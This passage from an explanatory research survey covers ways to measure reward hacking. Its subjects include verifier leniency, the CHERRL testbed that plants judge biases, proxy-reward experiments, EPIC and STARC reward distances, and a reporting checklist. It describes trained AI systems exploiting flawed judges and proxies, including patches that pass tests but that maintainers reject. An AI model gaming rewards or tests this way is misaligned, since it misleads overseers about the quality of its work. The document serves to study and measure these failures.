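Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues gave five candidate verifiers the same answers and rubrics, and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority verdict. The table gives the share of all verdicts in which the verifier credited a criterion and the panel did not.

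| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is clearly the most lenient of the five. The order of the top three is less certain, because the differences are small and the panel's mistakes could explain them. Even this controlled comparison does not show whether medicine or science is harder to grade, because GPT-4o-mini gave more wrong credits in science while Qwen3-30B-A3B gave more in medicine.

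A ranking also applies only to the quantity the protocol measures. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a judge using checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on the benchmark RewardBench, yet produced better models when used for training. Ranking these verifiers by accuracy would have put them in the wrong order for training.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which researchers add a chosen bias to the AI judge and watch how training exploits it. Because they know the planted flaw in advance, they can compare flaws without using another judge to find them. They still cannot calculate the full loss in quality, because they do not know the judge's other mistakes.

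### Worlds with a known true reward

Comparing different environments requires more than a planted flaw, because researchers need the whole true reward. Karwowski and colleagues had it because they generated it themselves. Their worlds included grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal, grids with a cliff to fall off, branching trees of choices, and worlds with random connections between up to 512 states. For each experiment, they drew two random reward functions, called one the true reward, and mixed the other into it to make ten proxies:

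proxy = (1 − t) × true reward + t × other reward

As t rises from 0 to 1, the proxy moves further from the true reward. A policy was optimised against each proxy with increasing pressure.

Every drop was measured on the same scale, from the worst policy to the best, so the drops could be compared to see what makes proxy failure more severe. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent gave little weight to the future. The number of available actions also affected the size of the drop, but the number of states made no significant difference.

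It also let them weigh the failure against a remedy. If one knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, one can stop optimising as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy reward

where distance measures how much the policy's pattern of actions has changed. This rule prevented every drop, but it often stopped too soon and gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. Among runs that would have had a drop, their fitted line implies that stopping early broke even at a drop of about 0.21. For smaller drops, it was on average better to accept the failure and keep optimising. The line explains only 23% of the variation, so it is a rough guide, but without a common scale nobody could have drawn it at all.

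A drop of 0.21 is about a fifth of the distance between the best and worst policies in a given world, so its severity still depends on how much worse the worst policy is than the best. The 19.3% figure also depends on which worlds and rewards the researchers sampled, so it is not an estimate of how often chatbot training goes wrong.

### EPIC and STARC

Researchers can also compare a proxy with the true reward before training anything. The difficulty is that two reward functions can look quite different and still recommend the same behaviour. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a door, and someone adds a bonus for each step towards the door and an equal penalty for each step away. The robot cannot profit from walking back and forth, so its best route does not change. The general form of this addition, called *potential shaping*, is

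new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ is any score for states and γ is the weight given to the next time step. Along a route, the added terms cancel except at the two ends.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores such differences, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes shaping and constant offsets by subtracting averages over states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and converts it:

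EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret:

regret ≤ 16K × size of the true reward × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

K is large when the chosen set of moves rarely includes moves that the trained policies make often.

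A maze reward called Mirage shows why the set of moves matters. It matches the true reward except near a false goal, which gives more reward than the real goal but which an agent moving at random rarely reaches.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, moves from random wandering | EPIC distance, moves from a mix of random and expert routes | True score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
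| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage produces a far worse policy than the reward learned from preferences, but it looks four times closer to the true reward when the moves come only from random wandering. The mixed set of moves ranks the two rewards correctly. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also objects that removing the shaping requires evaluating a learned reward on moves unlike those in its training data, where its values are unreliable.

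The STARC distances (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) ignore one more irrelevant difference. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 10 in both is equivalent on average to paying 20 in one and nothing in the other. STARC removes this difference along with shaping, then divides each reward by a measure of its size. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any given environment, there are positive constants L and U such that

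L × range × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × range × distance

The range is the difference between the best and worst policies on the true reward. Worst-case regret is the most true reward one could lose by switching to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss relative to the range, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. EPIC gives no such guarantee, because its limit depends on the overall size of the true reward, which can be large even when all policies do about equally well. (The angle that Karwowski and colleagues use is one of the STARC distances.)

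Even so, equal STARC distances in two environments need not mean equal regret, because L and U can differ between them. The figures also depend on how the distance is calculated. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. A variant that kept EPIC's first step but measured size and distance differently had a correlation of only 0.052. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distances ranked the rewards correctly but had the wrong sizes. The estimate for two equivalent rewards was about 0.90 when it should have been 0, and the estimate for an opposite reward was 1.71.

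All these calculations need the true reward, because without it there is nothing to measure the proxy's distance from. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that it is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest paying once for a good reference reward and using the triangle inequality:

distance from proxy to truth ≤ distance from proxy to reference + distance from reference to truth

The last term is the residual error expressed in a different unit, and someone still has to show that it is small. Another proposal is to group reward models that were trained in different ways, on the grounds that a larger group is more likely to be correct. Group size is weak evidence of correctness if the models share training data or blind spots.

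### A minimum report

Since no single figure suits every comparison, a study should report what readers need to calculate the one they want. Wahi asks researchers to give the proxy and reference scores separately, even if they also report the gap. Ulurmak and Kurban recorded each result in their survey with the conditions behind it, such as the dataset version, the judge and the number of attempts. The list below combines these suggestions with the details missing from the seven cases, using METR's maintainer study as an example.

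| What to report | In the maintainer study |
|---|---|
| Proxy and reference scores before and after optimisation, without rescaling | About 58% on the tests and 23% with maintainers; no scores from before optimisation |
| Each rescaling, with the range, spread or baseline behind it | Division by 68%, the acceptance rate for 47 human patches |
| What the percentages are percentages of, and any exclusions | Attempts at 95 issues, with patches that failed the tests counted as rejected |
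| Method and amount of optimisation, with results at several points | One attempt per issue; the training of these commercial models is not public |
| What the reference covers, and its error on the optimised system's outputs | Decisions to merge; error unknown, because no patch had two reviewers |
| How serious the failures are | Main reason for each rejection, and estimated progress towards a mergeable patch |
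| Uncertainty in every figure, including the baseline | Standard errors of 2.0 to 2.7 points, which leave out the uncertainty in the 68% |
| All the systems tested, including those that did not fail | Results for all five models |

Most of these items take little work to report once a study is complete, except the reference's error, which requires fresh human grades. Reporting uncertainty is easy but far from routine. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

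Ulurmak and Kurban kept only a narrower, qualitative claim where details of the protocol were missing. The GPT-4o update also supports only a claim of this kind.
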